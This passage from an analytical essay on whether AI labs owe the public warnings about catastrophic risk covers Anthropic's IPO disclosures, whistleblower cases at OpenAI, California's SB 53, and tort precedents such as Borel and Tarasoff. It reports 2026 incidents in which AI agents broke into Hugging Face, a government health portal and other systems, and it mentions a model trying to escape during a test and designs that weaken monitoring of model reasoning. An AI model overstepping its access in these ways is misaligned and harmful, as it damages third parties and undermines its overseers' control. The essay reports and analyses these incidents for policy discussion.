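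The quoted wording partly supports this criticism. It refers to concerns that exist within an organisation without identifying who holds them, and a company that meant to alarm people would have written it differently. The filing also gives no figure for spending on safety, although Anthropic had a relevant one. It had said in September that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July. The complaint about ordinary problems is weaker, since few businesses warn that their product might blackmail someone to avoid being switched off.

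Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, called Anthropic's risk factors the wildest in the history of share offerings. Reuters reported that few companies, if any, had ever suggested that their product could lead to human extinction. David Hsu, who studies technology companies at the Wharton School, told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race towards more autonomous AI while admitting that capability could outpace safety.

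These judgements differ mainly because Mowshowitz and the reporters are comparing the filing with different things. It is very frank for a prospectus, but rather muted for a company whose alignment lead thinks there is a more than 10% chance of everyone dying. The second comparison is the one that matters for a duty to warn, because the public needs to know what the builders believe.

The length of a risk section is a poor guide to how frank a company is being. The filing's risk section takes up 93 of its 335 pages and runs to about 69,800 words, more than four times as many as Meta used when it went public. But the second-longest in Mills's comparison, at 50,400 words, came from Quantinuum, a quantum-computing company, and few people think quantum computers could end humanity. Long risk sections mostly show that lawyers are careful. They can even make the important parts harder to find,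 since a reader has to get past warnings about data centres and staff turnover to reach the one about extinction.

SpaceX, which owns xAI and sold shares to the public in June 2026, devoted about 38 of the 277 pages in its prospectus to risks. That is 14%, half the proportion in Anthropic's. SpaceX also had to describe its rocket business, so the difference is only weak evidence that it was less candid about AI. OpenAI can't be compared yet because Altman has postponed its listing until at least 2027.

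Anthropic has amended its filing several times, and on November 2 it added that it "may imminently meet" a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for matching precautions to what its models can do. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the threshold is "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". In other words, Anthropic thinks AI may soon speed up AI research enough to trigger extra safety rules.

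This important news about timing first appeared in an amendment that most people probably read for the quarterly revenue. A company that wanted the public to know about the threshold could have put it at the top of its home page. Anthropic has since added a price range that would value it at up to $1.02 trillion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026), and on November 17 it filed a third amendment, offering 825 million shares.

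### How quickly the public heard about the break-ins

It is easier to check how quickly a lab reported an accident than what it believes. A lab that reports its accidents promptly gives people some reason to trust its account of dangers they cannot see. The table covers three cases from 2026 in which AI agents got into other organisations' systems.

| Case | When it happened | When the lab found out | When the public heard |
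|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20 | July 16, from Hugging Face, which did not yet know who was responsible; July 21, from OpenAI |
| OpenAI's agents and an Australian government health data portal | June | No date reported | By late September, from Australia's prime minister |
| Anthropic's models and three organisations | From April onwards | July, after the Hugging Face news | July 30, from Anthropic |

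OpenAI did well on disclosure in the Hugging Face case. According to its August 2026 technical report, it worked out on July 20 that its agents had probably carried out the attack, and it told the public the next day. Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood, published their own reports on the same day that OpenAI released its report. Altman has called the breach "still the most severe event we've seen".

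OpenAI's record on noticing incidents is much worse. The agents had finished a week before OpenAI realised they were involved, and by then the victim had already announced the attack. A lab can't warn people about something it hasn't noticed, so a promise to disclose incidents depends on the lab's monitoring. Anthropic was also slow to notice. It reported its three break-ins quickly once it had found them, but the earliest dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency, and Anthropic went looking only after OpenAI's incident.

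The Australian case looks worse. OpenAI's agents got into the health data portal in June, and Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, described the intrusion at the United Nations about three months later. His deputy called it "utterly unacceptable", and at the end of September OpenAI apologised and promised a task force with local experts. How serious the failure was depends on when OpenAI found out, which Hindustan Times does not report. If OpenAI learned of the breach in September, its monitoring had missed an intrusion into a government system for months. If it learned in June or July, it kept quiet, or told only the Australian government, while it was publicly apologising to Hugging Face.

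Other incidents reached the public through outsiders. Reuters revealed in early September that a swarm of OpenAI agents had taken over a communally edited German website earlier in the year. By the end of the month, Reuters had counted more than 15 OpenAI-related incidents disclosed within two months, some by the company and some by others. In late September, OpenAI announced that its agents had accessed public information on two US government websites and that it had found no evidence of compromised accounts. Later that day, it admitted that its agents had leaked 53 images belonging to ChatGPT users.

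Ranking the labs by the number of incidents would be unfair, because a lab that searches its records and publishes what it finds will look worse than one that doesn't search. But the incidents do show that the public cannot yet rely on hearing from the labs first.

### What experts wanted from the labs in 2023

People who work on AI governance were asking for this kind of candour before most of these events. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), written for the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), reports a survey of experts from AGI labs, universities and nonprofits about 50 things that labs might do. The survey ran from April 26 to May 8, 2023, and 51 of the 92 people invited replied.

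One of the 50 statements was that labs should publish their views on the risks and benefits of AGI, "including the level of risk they are willing to take". Of the 51 experts, 44 agreed, 25 of them strongly, and only one disagreed. The lab employees in the sample supported the statement about as much as the other experts did, so the labs can't easily dismiss it as something outsiders want to impose on them.

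The experts agreed with nearly every statement, and average agreement was 85%, so the 86% for this one is less impressive than it looks. Schuett and colleagues suspect that the abstract wording raised agreement, since it is easier to favour publishing one's views than publishing a particular number. They had also chosen people with a record in AGI safety and governance, who were likely to support more of it.

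On another item, only 20 of 36 experts agreed that labs should notify the people a powerful model will harm before releasing it, and eight said they didn't know. This was among the least popular proposals on the list. Perhaps the experts doubted that a lab could identify those people in advance. But the result suggests that even specialists who wanted labs to publish their views had not thought of the public as people a lab has to notify.

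More than three years later, the labs have done only part of what the 44 experts wanted. Amodei's 10–25% is an estimate of the risk, not of how much risk Anthropic is willing to take. Altman came closer to setting a limit when he called a 10% chance of extinction by the end of the decade unacceptable, but that limit means little until OpenAI says how high it thinks the risk is.

### Three labs against the five parts of a warning

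The table compares what three labs have said with the five things a sufficient warning seems to need. The Anthropic entries draw on the prospectus, the document about Claude's character and Amodei's public remarks. The OpenAI entries draw on the company's policy documents and incident reports and on Altman's statements. The Google DeepMind entries draw on the 2025 safety paper and the public forecasts of the lab's leaders. "In part" marks anything vague, and anything an executive has said but the company has not.

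| Part of the warning | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| The harm | Yes: "existential risks to humanity" | In part: "drastic accidents" from the company, extinction from Altman | In part: types of danger, but not how AGI could cause extinction |
| Its probability | In part: Amodei's own 10–25% | No | No |
| What remains unknown | Yes: the limits of its safety tests | In part: reports on particular incidents | In part: differing forecasts of when AGI will arrive |
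| Why the work continues | Yes: the "calculated bet" | Yes: the benefits are too great to stop forever | In part: the expected benefits |
| What people can do | In part: Amodei asks for laws | In part: Altman wants democratic decisions | No |

On almost any reading of the table, none of the three labs has given a complete warning, and Anthropic has come closest. Individual entries are debatable. A reader who thinks a chief executive speaks for the company would upgrade several of them, and one who wants practical instructions would mark the whole last row "no".

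The gap on the probability of catastrophe would be the easiest to fill. No lab has published an estimate in its own name, although lab leaders already have the opinions needed to produce one. Amodei has even given his own figure, which removes most of the embarrassment of publishing one.

A reader has to put together even Anthropic's column from separate sources. The reason for continuing comes from a text written mainly for an AI model, the unknowns from a document for investors, and the probability from remarks to journalists. If a drug company told its shareholders about a fatal side effect, mentioned the odds in an interview and explained elsewhere why it kept selling the drug, few patients would feel warned, because they would expect to find all of it in the leaflet.

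## What commercial secrecy may and may not cover

A lab that has given the public only part of a warning may say it is not free to give the rest, because a fuller account would help competitors or thieves, break contracts, or teach somebody how to do harm. Each of these reasons is sometimes valid, but companies can easily use them to withhold much more than they justify.

### Four reasons to keep a secret

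A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. In an AI lab, the obvious examples are training methods, data and the model's internal design. Few investors would pay billions of dollars to develop a better method if the company then had to give it away. But the leaders' estimate of the chance of extinction does not fit this definition well. If a rival learned, for example, that OpenAI's leaders put the chance at 10%, it could not use that number to build anything. Publishing the estimate might lose the company some customers, but most bad news can do that, and it does not make the news a trade secret.

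Theft is a more serious worry. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model and can try to remove its safeguards. In October 2026 federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. Five people familiar with the matter said staff had warned the company's leaders for years that outsiders, including foreign governments, could get at its technology fairly easily. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions showed its security programme was working. So some of the people who wanted more secrecy at OpenAI were employees, and anyone who fears AGI should want the weights protected from theft.

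Employees also promise to keep their employer's secrets. That promise has some moral weight, but it can't cancel the claims of people who had no part in it. If a builder and his foreman agree not to mention that a wall is about to fall onto the pavement, passers-by still have a claim to be told.

Finally, some true information is dangerous in itself. A lab should keep a working recipe for a pathogen secret even if disclosing it would not help competitors, breach a contract or expose the lab to theft.

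### What a warning needs

A warning has to tell people that a danger exists, how large it is and what the evidence is. It can leave out instructions for reproducing the danger, as the bird flu dispute showed.

| What the lab knows | Does a warning need it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The leaders' estimate of the risk | Yes | People cannot judge the danger without some idea of its size |
| That a model tried to escape during a test | Yes | It is evidence, and it does not help anyone build a model |
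| How the lab ran the test | In outline | Readers need to know how far to trust the result |
| That a new design makes the model harder to monitor | Yes | It changes the danger, whatever the design is |
| The design itself, and the training methods | No | They help competitors more than the public |
| The model's weights | No | Anyone who has them has the model |
| Details of a software flaw the model found | No, at least until someone fixes it | Attackers could use them |

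The hardest question is how much of its evidence a lab may keep secret. Saying only that its tests were worrying tells people very little, but publishing every prompt may help an attacker. Outside evaluators could read the details in confidence and tell the public whether the lab's summary is fair, though this depends on what the lab lets them see and repeat. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share from a pilot project, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Anthropic agreed to give METR staff access like an employee's, but excluded model architectures, which it thinks are especially likely to leak.

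### Results from models that nobody outside has seen

Suppose a lab finds that an unreleased model can guide someone with no training through making a dangerous virus. No customer can use the model yet, so the lab may think there is nobody to warn. It may add that rivals would learn from an announcement that such a model is possible, and that thieves would learn it is worth stealing.

A model can do damage without being on sale, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. A competitor only a few months behind may also soon have an equally capable model and release it. The public therefore has good reason to want to know the result, roughly how sure the lab is of it, and something of what the lab is doing in response. The lab can keep the name of the virus, the prompts and the training method secret.

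A short delay also seems reasonable, as long as the silence has a fixed end, like the 90 days common in computer security.

California's legislators preferred more secrecy than this. While drafting SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI, they removed risk assessments of internally used models from the public disclosure rules, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. Large developers must instead send summaries in confidence to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and these are exempt from the public records law. Officials may therefore learn that a model inside a lab is dangerous while voters do not. Keeping the details secret is sensible, but none of the four reasons seems to justify hiding a one-line conclusion.

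### Information hazards

In a 2011 paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom named this kind of danger an "information hazard", which he defined as the risk that spreading true information will do harm directly or help someone do harm. He sorted these hazards into many types.

A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. A warning about AI can nearly always leave such details out.

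An idea hazard is a general idea that is dangerous even without the details. Szilard faced one in 1945, when he could not mention the danger without revealing the bomb. A lab that advertises its plan to build AGI can't claim that a warning would reveal the idea of AGI. It might still discover a narrower idea worth hiding, such as a cheap change to training that makes any model much more capable. Even a vague announcement could send other people looking for it. The lab could still warn, without saying why, that models may improve faster than people expect.

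Bostrom also described attention hazards, which are harder to dismiss, where publicity directs people to something they could already have found. In 2023 Sam Altman wrote that he thought Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning about AGI for many years, had done more than anyone else to accelerate it, because he got so many people interested. If Altman is right, early warnings helped to start the race. But this is now a much weaker reason for silence. Investors may value a single lab at about a trillion dollars, and almost everyone with enough money to build AGI already knows about it.

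### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom and two other philosophers, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, described a further problem with leaving disclosure to individuals. Suppose that 20 scientists each know how to make a virus more contagious, and that publishing the method would do more harm than good. Each decides alone whether to publish. They are careful, so each has only a 5% chance of wrongly judging that publishing is safe.

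The chance that all 20 judge correctly is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, which is about 36%. So the chance that at least one of them publishes is:

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

The method gets out about two times in three, even though every scientist is right 95% of the time. Bostrom and his co-authors call this the unilateralist's curse. The person who makes the largest mistake in favour of acting decides for everyone. The calculation assumes that the scientists err independently. If the same misleading evidence would fool all or none of them, the chance is only 5%.

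They recommend that people in this position give weight to what the others think instead of relying on their own judgement. If publishing required two of the 20 scientists to judge it safe, the chance of a wrong release would fall to 26%, and if it required three, to about 8%.

The unilateralist's curse is a good reason for a lab employee not to publish weights, an exploit or a cheap way to strip a model's safeguards. One person can publish them irreversibly, and colleagues who know the same thing may have kept quiet because they correctly saw the danger.

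A general warning about AGI differs from the release of a virus because people can argue with a mistaken warning and correct it. An employee who gives one also reveals almost nothing new, since the heads of three labs said publicly in 2023 that AI might lead to extinction. Her colleagues may be silent because they want to keep their jobs or have signed an agreement not to speak, so their silence is poor evidence that they think a warning would be harmful.

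The same arithmetic can count against silence. Suppose a warning would do good but needs approval from 20 people at a company, including its lawyers, press officers and investor relations staff. If each independently has a 5% chance of wrongly objecting, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them blocks it. Large companies often need many approvals before they publish anything, so a lab should probably worry about blocking a good warning at least as much as about a reckless employee.

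The unilateralist's curse can still apply to a warning that reveals new information. Before an employee takes an alarming test result to a newspaper, she should discuss it with a few colleagues who understand it, including what an attacker could learn from it. She can do so only if her employer allows that discussion.

### What tobacco companies and Exxon held back

In January 1954 American cigarette makers published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. They said there was no proof that cigarettes caused lung cancer, and promised to put people's health above every other consideration. In 1963 the general counsel of Brown & Williamson, one of those companies, wrote in an internal memo that it was in the business of selling nicotine, which he called addictive. In 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies still told Congress that they did not believe nicotine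 was addictive. In 2006 a federal judge found that the major companies had deceived the public for decades.

Tobacco companies did have real trade secrets. A Massachusetts law would have made them disclose the ingredients of each brand, and a federal appeals court struck it down in 2002 because it would have destroyed the value of their recipes. But the public could learn that smoking kills without knowing the recipes, so a company could have admitted the danger and still protected its blend of flavourings.

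Brown & Williamson also used a contract to keep the danger quiet. Its former head of research, Jeffrey Wigand, had signed a confidentiality agreement. In 1995 he told CBS in an interview what the company knew, but the network at first held the interview back because its lawyers feared a lawsuit for inducing him to break the agreement. Brown & Williamson sued Wigand and later dropped the case as part of a settlement with the states.

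Exxon is a more complicated example. In a 2023 study in *Science*, Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes compared the global warming projections that the company's scientists had produced or reported between 1977 and 2003 with the temperatures that followed. They found that 63% to 83% of the projections were accurate, depending on the method of comparison. On average, the scientists had projected warming of 0.2°C per decade, which is about what happened. Meanwhile, the company told the public that the science was too uncertain to act on. In 2000 it ran a newspaper advertisement headed "Unsettled Science". ExxonMobil has denied that it misled anybody.

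Exxon's scientists published some of the projections in academic journals, where a climate scientist could have found them. But a motorist who saw only the company's advertisements would have been misled.

The leaders of AI labs often talk about the danger of AI, and none of the big labs has run a campaign to deny that it could be catastrophic, although Zuckerberg complains about "doom". It would therefore be unfair to say that the labs are behaving like the tobacco companies. They also have nothing as solid as Exxon's projections, which anyone could later check against measured temperatures.

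In one respect, though, a lab's secrecy could matter more than a tobacco or oil company's, because outsiders can't study an unreleased model unless the lab lets them. Doctors could study smokers without asking a cigarette company, and climatologists could measure the air without asking Exxon.

### Daniel Kokotajlo and OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. OpenAI asked him to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise never to criticise the company. He refused, although he stood to lose shares he had already earned, worth nearly $2 million (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, 2026).

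William Saunders, who had left OpenAI two months earlier, later described the terms to a Senate committee. The San Francisco Public Press quotes him as saying that people who didn't sign would lose all their equity, while people who did had to "not tell anybody that you'd signed this agreement". The second condition was particularly bad for the public, because anyone who noticed that former employees seldom criticised OpenAI couldn't tell whether they were content or had been paid to say nothing.

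Vox reported on the agreements in May 2024. Altman said he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the threat to people's equity, and that OpenAI had never taken anyone's vested shares. Vox then published company documents containing the provision, some with Altman's signature. Within days OpenAI began releasing former employees from their non-disparagement agreements. It did so because of the publicity and not the law, which Sayidali and colleagues say "offered scant protection".

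None of the four reasons for secrecy could justify these non-disparagement agreements, because OpenAI could have protected all its technical secrets with confidentiality agreements alone. The non-disparagement agreements forbade even criticism that revealed no secrets, so a former employee could not have called OpenAI's public statements reckless.

The affair also exposes a weakness in De George's rule that an employee need not go public at excessive cost to herself. Two million dollars is an excessive cost for almost anyone, so OpenAI could have released nearly all its staff from the duty to warn by adding one clause to a contract. The company should not benefit from that excuse. If it makes a warning too expensive for its employees to give, its own duty to warn becomes stronger.

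### The Right to Warn letter

On June 4, 2024, Kokotajlo, Saunders and 11 other people published an open letter. Eleven of the 13 were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two were a current and a former employee of Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four current OpenAI employees. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

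*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024) says that AI companies have a lot of information about the dangers of their systems that nobody else has, but only weak obligations to share it with governments and none to share it with civil society. Employees could tell the public, but "broad confidentiality agreements" stop them. Ordinary whistleblower laws do not help much because they cover illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried the letter's signatories were legal.

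They asked the companies to commit to four principles:

1. A company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risk, or punish such criticism by interfering with someone's vested equity.
2. It will set up a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support open criticism, and let employees raise concerns with the public as well as with those bodies, as long as they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
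4. It will not retaliate against employees who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The letter leaves a good deal of room for secrecy. It says that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily, and that employees should first use an adequate anonymous process if the company has one. It calls for a right to go straight to the public only while no such process exists. This is close to De George's view of when an employee may go public.

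The third principle has a loophole, since a company can call almost anything a trade secret. The categories in the table above would help to close it by letting an employee say that a test went badly but not publish the training code. The fourth principle covers the cases in between, but only after the other channels have failed, and a company may not agree that they have.

OpenAI replied that it agreed rigorous debate was crucial and said it already had an anonymous hotline. Google declined to comment. In October 2024, OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns. The same month, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy to promise that no non-disparagement clause would stop staff from publicly raising safety concerns or revealing that the clause existed. That more or less satisfies the first principle. The labs did not adopt the whole letter, and the fourth principle was the hardest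 for a company to accept.

By September 2026, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks could say publicly that AI might kill everyone while still working at Anthropic. So employees can share alarming opinions, at least at Anthropic, but it is less clear what happens to those who share information.

### Three researchers and a secret design

In September 2026 OpenAI's security team called in three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Hindustan Times reported that the company suspected them of telling an outside safety researcher about its model architectures. Some of them had been using disappearing messages on Signal to talk to that person. OpenAI fired all three a week later.

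OpenAI said that the researchers it fired had broken "clear policies for handling sensitive information", and denied firing them for raising safety concerns. According to Huo (2026), in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, the researchers say that the company punished them for being outspoken and never gave them a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Outsiders can't tell who is right because the evidence is confidential.

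OpenAI's reasoning models write out their steps before they answer, and researchers can read these steps for signs of misbehavior. The three had argued inside the company that some new architectures might improve performance but make models harder to understand or control. Their dispute is a hard case because an architecture is one of the clearest trade secrets a lab has, yet the public clearly should know whether people will still be able to monitor the next model.

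A lab should be able to disclose a safety concern without disclosing the design that raises it. OpenAI could announce that it was considering a design that would make its models' reasoning harder to read, and say how much harder, while keeping the design secret. Competitors would learn that the company thought such a design worth trying, but that seems a small disadvantage compared with the benefit of letting people know that one of the main ways of checking on AI might disappear. OpenAI had a reasonable complaint if the researchers passed on the design itself, but not if they passed on only the concern.

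In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Karl Koch (2026) took the firings as evidence that self-policing is dangerous. He runs a nonprofit that supports AI whistleblowers, so he is hardly neutral, but a politician could draw the same conclusion. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that at the end of October, 20 House Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers at OpenAI and to keep the company's pause on new models until independent oversight existed.

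### What protects an insider in California

Older Californian law protected employees only when they reported a violation of the law. SB 53 also protects some AI employees who report catastrophic risks that break no law, which LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counts as an important advance. SB 53 also requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for reports, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it and tell the board about the reports every quarter.

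Only a "covered employee", someone whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, has the right to report a catastrophic risk. Early drafts included any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer. The legislature replaced this wording between September 2 and 5, 2025, shortly before the bill passed, according to the San Francisco Public Press. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a group that co-sponsored the bill, told the paper that companies had worried about bad publicity and losing trade secrets. He thought the law had to balance these worries against public safety. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, said he could not recall the details of the late changes.

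Protecting trade secrets is a poor reason for this amendment. The law protects reports to officials and to people inside the company, and neither group is likely to build a rival model. A junior engineer who reports a danger to California's attorney general reveals no more than a safety manager who does the same.

SB 53 can protect employees who give a warning before harm occurs, although the Public Press's comparison with laws for other industries lists it as offering no such protection. The statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, protects a covered employee who has "reasonable cause to believe" that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. People can have good reason to believe that before anyone is hurt. The critics have a stronger objection to the threshold, which is a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing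 more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. LawAI points out that a risk of 49 deaths would apparently not count. A threat of extinction would easily qualify, but an employee may notice a smaller danger first.

The pretraining researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 10% may well not be covered, since her job is to make the model capable. LawAI thinks courts may have to decide how broadly the definition applies. According to FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code*, she would still have the right of every Californian employee to report a violation. That right may be useful because SB 53 also forbids large developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If she believed her company had publicly understated the danger in that way, she could tell the attorney general.

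SB 53 does not explicitly protect an employee who discloses a danger to the public, even when the danger is imminent. California also exempts covered employees' reports from its public records law, so an official who received one might never publish it. SB 53 would not clearly help the three researchers OpenAI fired either, even if everything they were suspected of telling an outside safety researcher was true and important, because that person was neither an official nor a colleague.

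Under SB 53, a company that retaliates against a whistleblower faces a fine of up to $10,000, which is very little for a business with more than $500 million in revenue. A lawsuit could cost it much more. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, credited the law with recognising that employees need a secure channel and knowledge of their rights. But the law does not address taking back someone's equity, which is how OpenAI had put pressure on Kokotajlo.

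### The federal bill, and Europe

Congress has been considering a wider law, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, since Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it on May 15, 2025. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken the law. It would also stop companies from enforcing nondisclosure agreements against them. Twenty-two groups wrote to the responsible committee in support, according to Grassley's office in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

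The bill had not passed as of the latest reports. In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass it in the Senate by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. On November 5, The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) described it as pending. On November 26, Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that the House version had not had a markup, the session at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it. Grassley had also proposed nearly the same protections in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

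By December 4 Congress had three broader bills on frontier AI before it. None would override stronger state laws, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford note in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), so they should leave California's and New York's protections in place. New York's labour law covers employees who reasonably believe there is a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, with no threshold of 50 deaths.

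Sayidali and colleagues support Grassley's bill but would change three things. First, the bill would help people only after they had spoken, and many never speak because they don't know that their nondisclosure agreement is unenforceable. The SEC deals with this problem by treating a silencing agreement as a violation even if nobody enforces it. Second, the bill would leave out unpaid outside testers, whose access a lab can cut off. Third, it doesn't clearly count taking back equity as retaliation, which Sayidali and colleagues would fix with one sentence. The third change seems the most urgent, given what happened at OpenAI.

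Grassley's bill would protect people who report to the government or their managers. It probably wouldn't protect an employee who went straight to a newspaper. American lawmakers have mostly assumed that insiders should warn officials, and that officials will tell the public if necessary.

European law gives more protection to someone who tells the public. Under the EU's whistleblower directive of 2019, a person can go public if she has reported a breach to the authorities and they have not acted in time. She can go public immediately if she has good reason to think the breach is an imminent danger to the public, for example because it risks irreversible damage. The directive covers contractors, and LawAI notes that it also protects whistleblowers' relatives, which would matter in San Francisco, where couples often both work in AI. Since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the EU's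 AI Act, and the European Commission's AI Office runs an anonymous channel for reporting them. The directive doesn't protect someone who reports that her employer is doing something dangerous but legal.

Britain is outside the EU, but its own 1998 whistleblowing law covers disclosures about danger to anyone's health or safety, even if the danger is legal. In exceptionally serious cases, it can protect an employee who goes to the press without telling her employer first, if doing so is reasonable. A Google DeepMind researcher in London may therefore have better legal protection for warning the public than someone doing the same job in California.

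## What the law already requires

In the United States and Europe, courts and legislators have attached duties to warn to particular relationships, such as those between a manufacturer and its customers or a company and its shareholders. Most of the people an AGI could harm have no such relationship with the lab that builds it, and no American or European law imposes a general duty on companies to warn the public that their work might kill people.

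In September 2026, Kang (2026) asked in the legal news service Law360 whether anyone can sue over an existential threat "before disaster strikes". Within two months, a group of nonprofits and the state of California had each filed a suit that may help answer that question.

### Asbestos and the duty of manufacturers

Manufacturers have the oldest and best-developed duty to warn. American courts often follow the American Law Institute's summary of the law, the Restatement (Third) of Torts, whose 1998 volume covers products. Under its test, a product is defective if reasonable instructions or warnings could have reduced its foreseeable risks and leaving them out makes the product "not reasonably safe". A well-made ladder can still be defective if the manufacturer doesn't warn the buyer that it conducts electricity.

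The leading example is *Borel v. Fibreboard*, in which a federal appeals court upheld a verdict against asbestos manufacturers in 1973. Clarence Borel had installed insulation in Texas for 33 years, breathing asbestos dust, and died of the disease it caused before his case came to trial. The court held the manufacturers to the knowledge of experts in their field, so they had to follow the research and test their own products. They could not excuse their silence by saying they had never looked into the danger. The judges also thought that a worker was entitled to decide for himself whether a job was worth the risk.

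In the 1960s, some of the manufacturers printed a caution that inhaling too much asbestos over a long period might be harmful. The court found this inadequate because it didn't tell workers that the dust could kill them. A lab that expected a serious chance of extinction but mentioned only "novel safety concerns" would have difficulty meeting that standard.

Unlike Borel, who handled asbestos every day, most victims of an AGI catastrophe would be bystanders, but that alone does not defeat a claim. In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), California's Supreme Court let people sue over a defective car that had hit theirs. The court thought bystanders deserved more protection than buyers, if anything, because they have no chance to inspect the product or choose a different one. Its reasoning is close to the moral argument about people who never agreed to the development of AGI.

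But compensating bystanders for a defect is different from warning them about it. A product warning normally goes to the user, whose care then protects the people nearby as well. If a model escapes its developer's control, careful use will hardly protect anyone. A claimant must also show that a warning would have prevented the harm, and a person who heard that AGI might kill everybody could do very little about it alone. The Restatement's rule on warnings after a sale is even harder for a claimant to satisfy, because the seller has to warn only if it can identify the people at risk and they can act on the warning.

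Courts also worry about how far a duty would extend. In *Kesner v. Superior Court* (2016), California's Supreme Court held that employers had to take care not to let workers carry asbestos home on their clothes. It limited the duty to members of the worker's household, partly because it feared an unmanageable number of claims, although friends and fellow passengers could breathe the same fibres. A court that set that limit is unlikely to recognise a duty to everyone in the world.

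Timing is an even bigger obstacle, because product liability compensates people for injuries. A claim over extinction would be premature before the event, and nobody would be alive to bring one afterward. The Restatement also covers only companies that sell or distribute products, and the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were experimental and had not been sold.

Finally, sellers need not warn people about dangers that are already generally known. A lab could argue that the risk of extinction is generally known because its chief executive has often talked about it on television. That argument fails if Alfour is right that most laypeople have never heard of the danger.

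People have nonetheless begun to bring failure-to-warn claims against AI companies. In one case described by the law firm McGuireWoods (2025), the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI knew ChatGPT's humanlike manner hid its limitations and encouraged people to use it in place of human support. The firm calls the legal theories in such cases untested. In Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, a plaintiff in Hawaii accuses the company of failing to warn about known risks, such as misinformation and deceptive behaviour by its systems, and of creating a public nuisance in the state. Only the Hawaii claim rests on something like a duty to the public, and it too concerns systems already in use.

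### Tarasoff and the school shooting at Tumbler Ridge

A company can also owe a duty to someone who has never bought anything from it, if it knows that that particular person is in danger. The model is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar told his psychologist at a university hospital that he meant to kill a young woman. The psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. Campus police detained Poddar briefly and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and two months later he killed her.

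California's Supreme Court held that a therapist who realises, or should realise, that a patient is a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Often this means warning the victim or calling the police. The court thought the therapist's relationship with the patient was enough to create this duty, although people ordinarily don't have to protect a stranger from a third person. It accepted that the duty would sometimes override a patient's confidentiality.

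Four years later, the same court interpreted the duty narrowly in *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980). The county had released a young offender who had said he would kill a child in the neighbourhood, and he did so within a day. The court held that the county had no duty to warn local parents because he had not threatened a particular child. The judges also doubted that a general warning would have helped, since parents could not have watched their children much more closely than they already did.

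This distinction now matters to chatbot companies. In February 2026 a gunman attacked a school at Tumbler Ridge in British Columbia. The province has since sued OpenAI, alleging that it failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). CNA's *California sues OpenAI over AI models’ cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies* reports more than 30 other lawsuits over the shooting. OpenAI has called the shooting a tragedy and said that it has strengthened ChatGPT's safeguards.

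The argument for extending *Tarasoff* to chatbot companies is that they may have a written record of somebody's plans and could call the police with little effort. Some plaintiffs have unintentionally strengthened the comparison with therapists. The lawsuit that McGuireWoods describes accuses OpenAI of in effect practising psychotherapy without a licence. If a court agreed, OpenAI would find it harder to deny having any of a therapist's duties.

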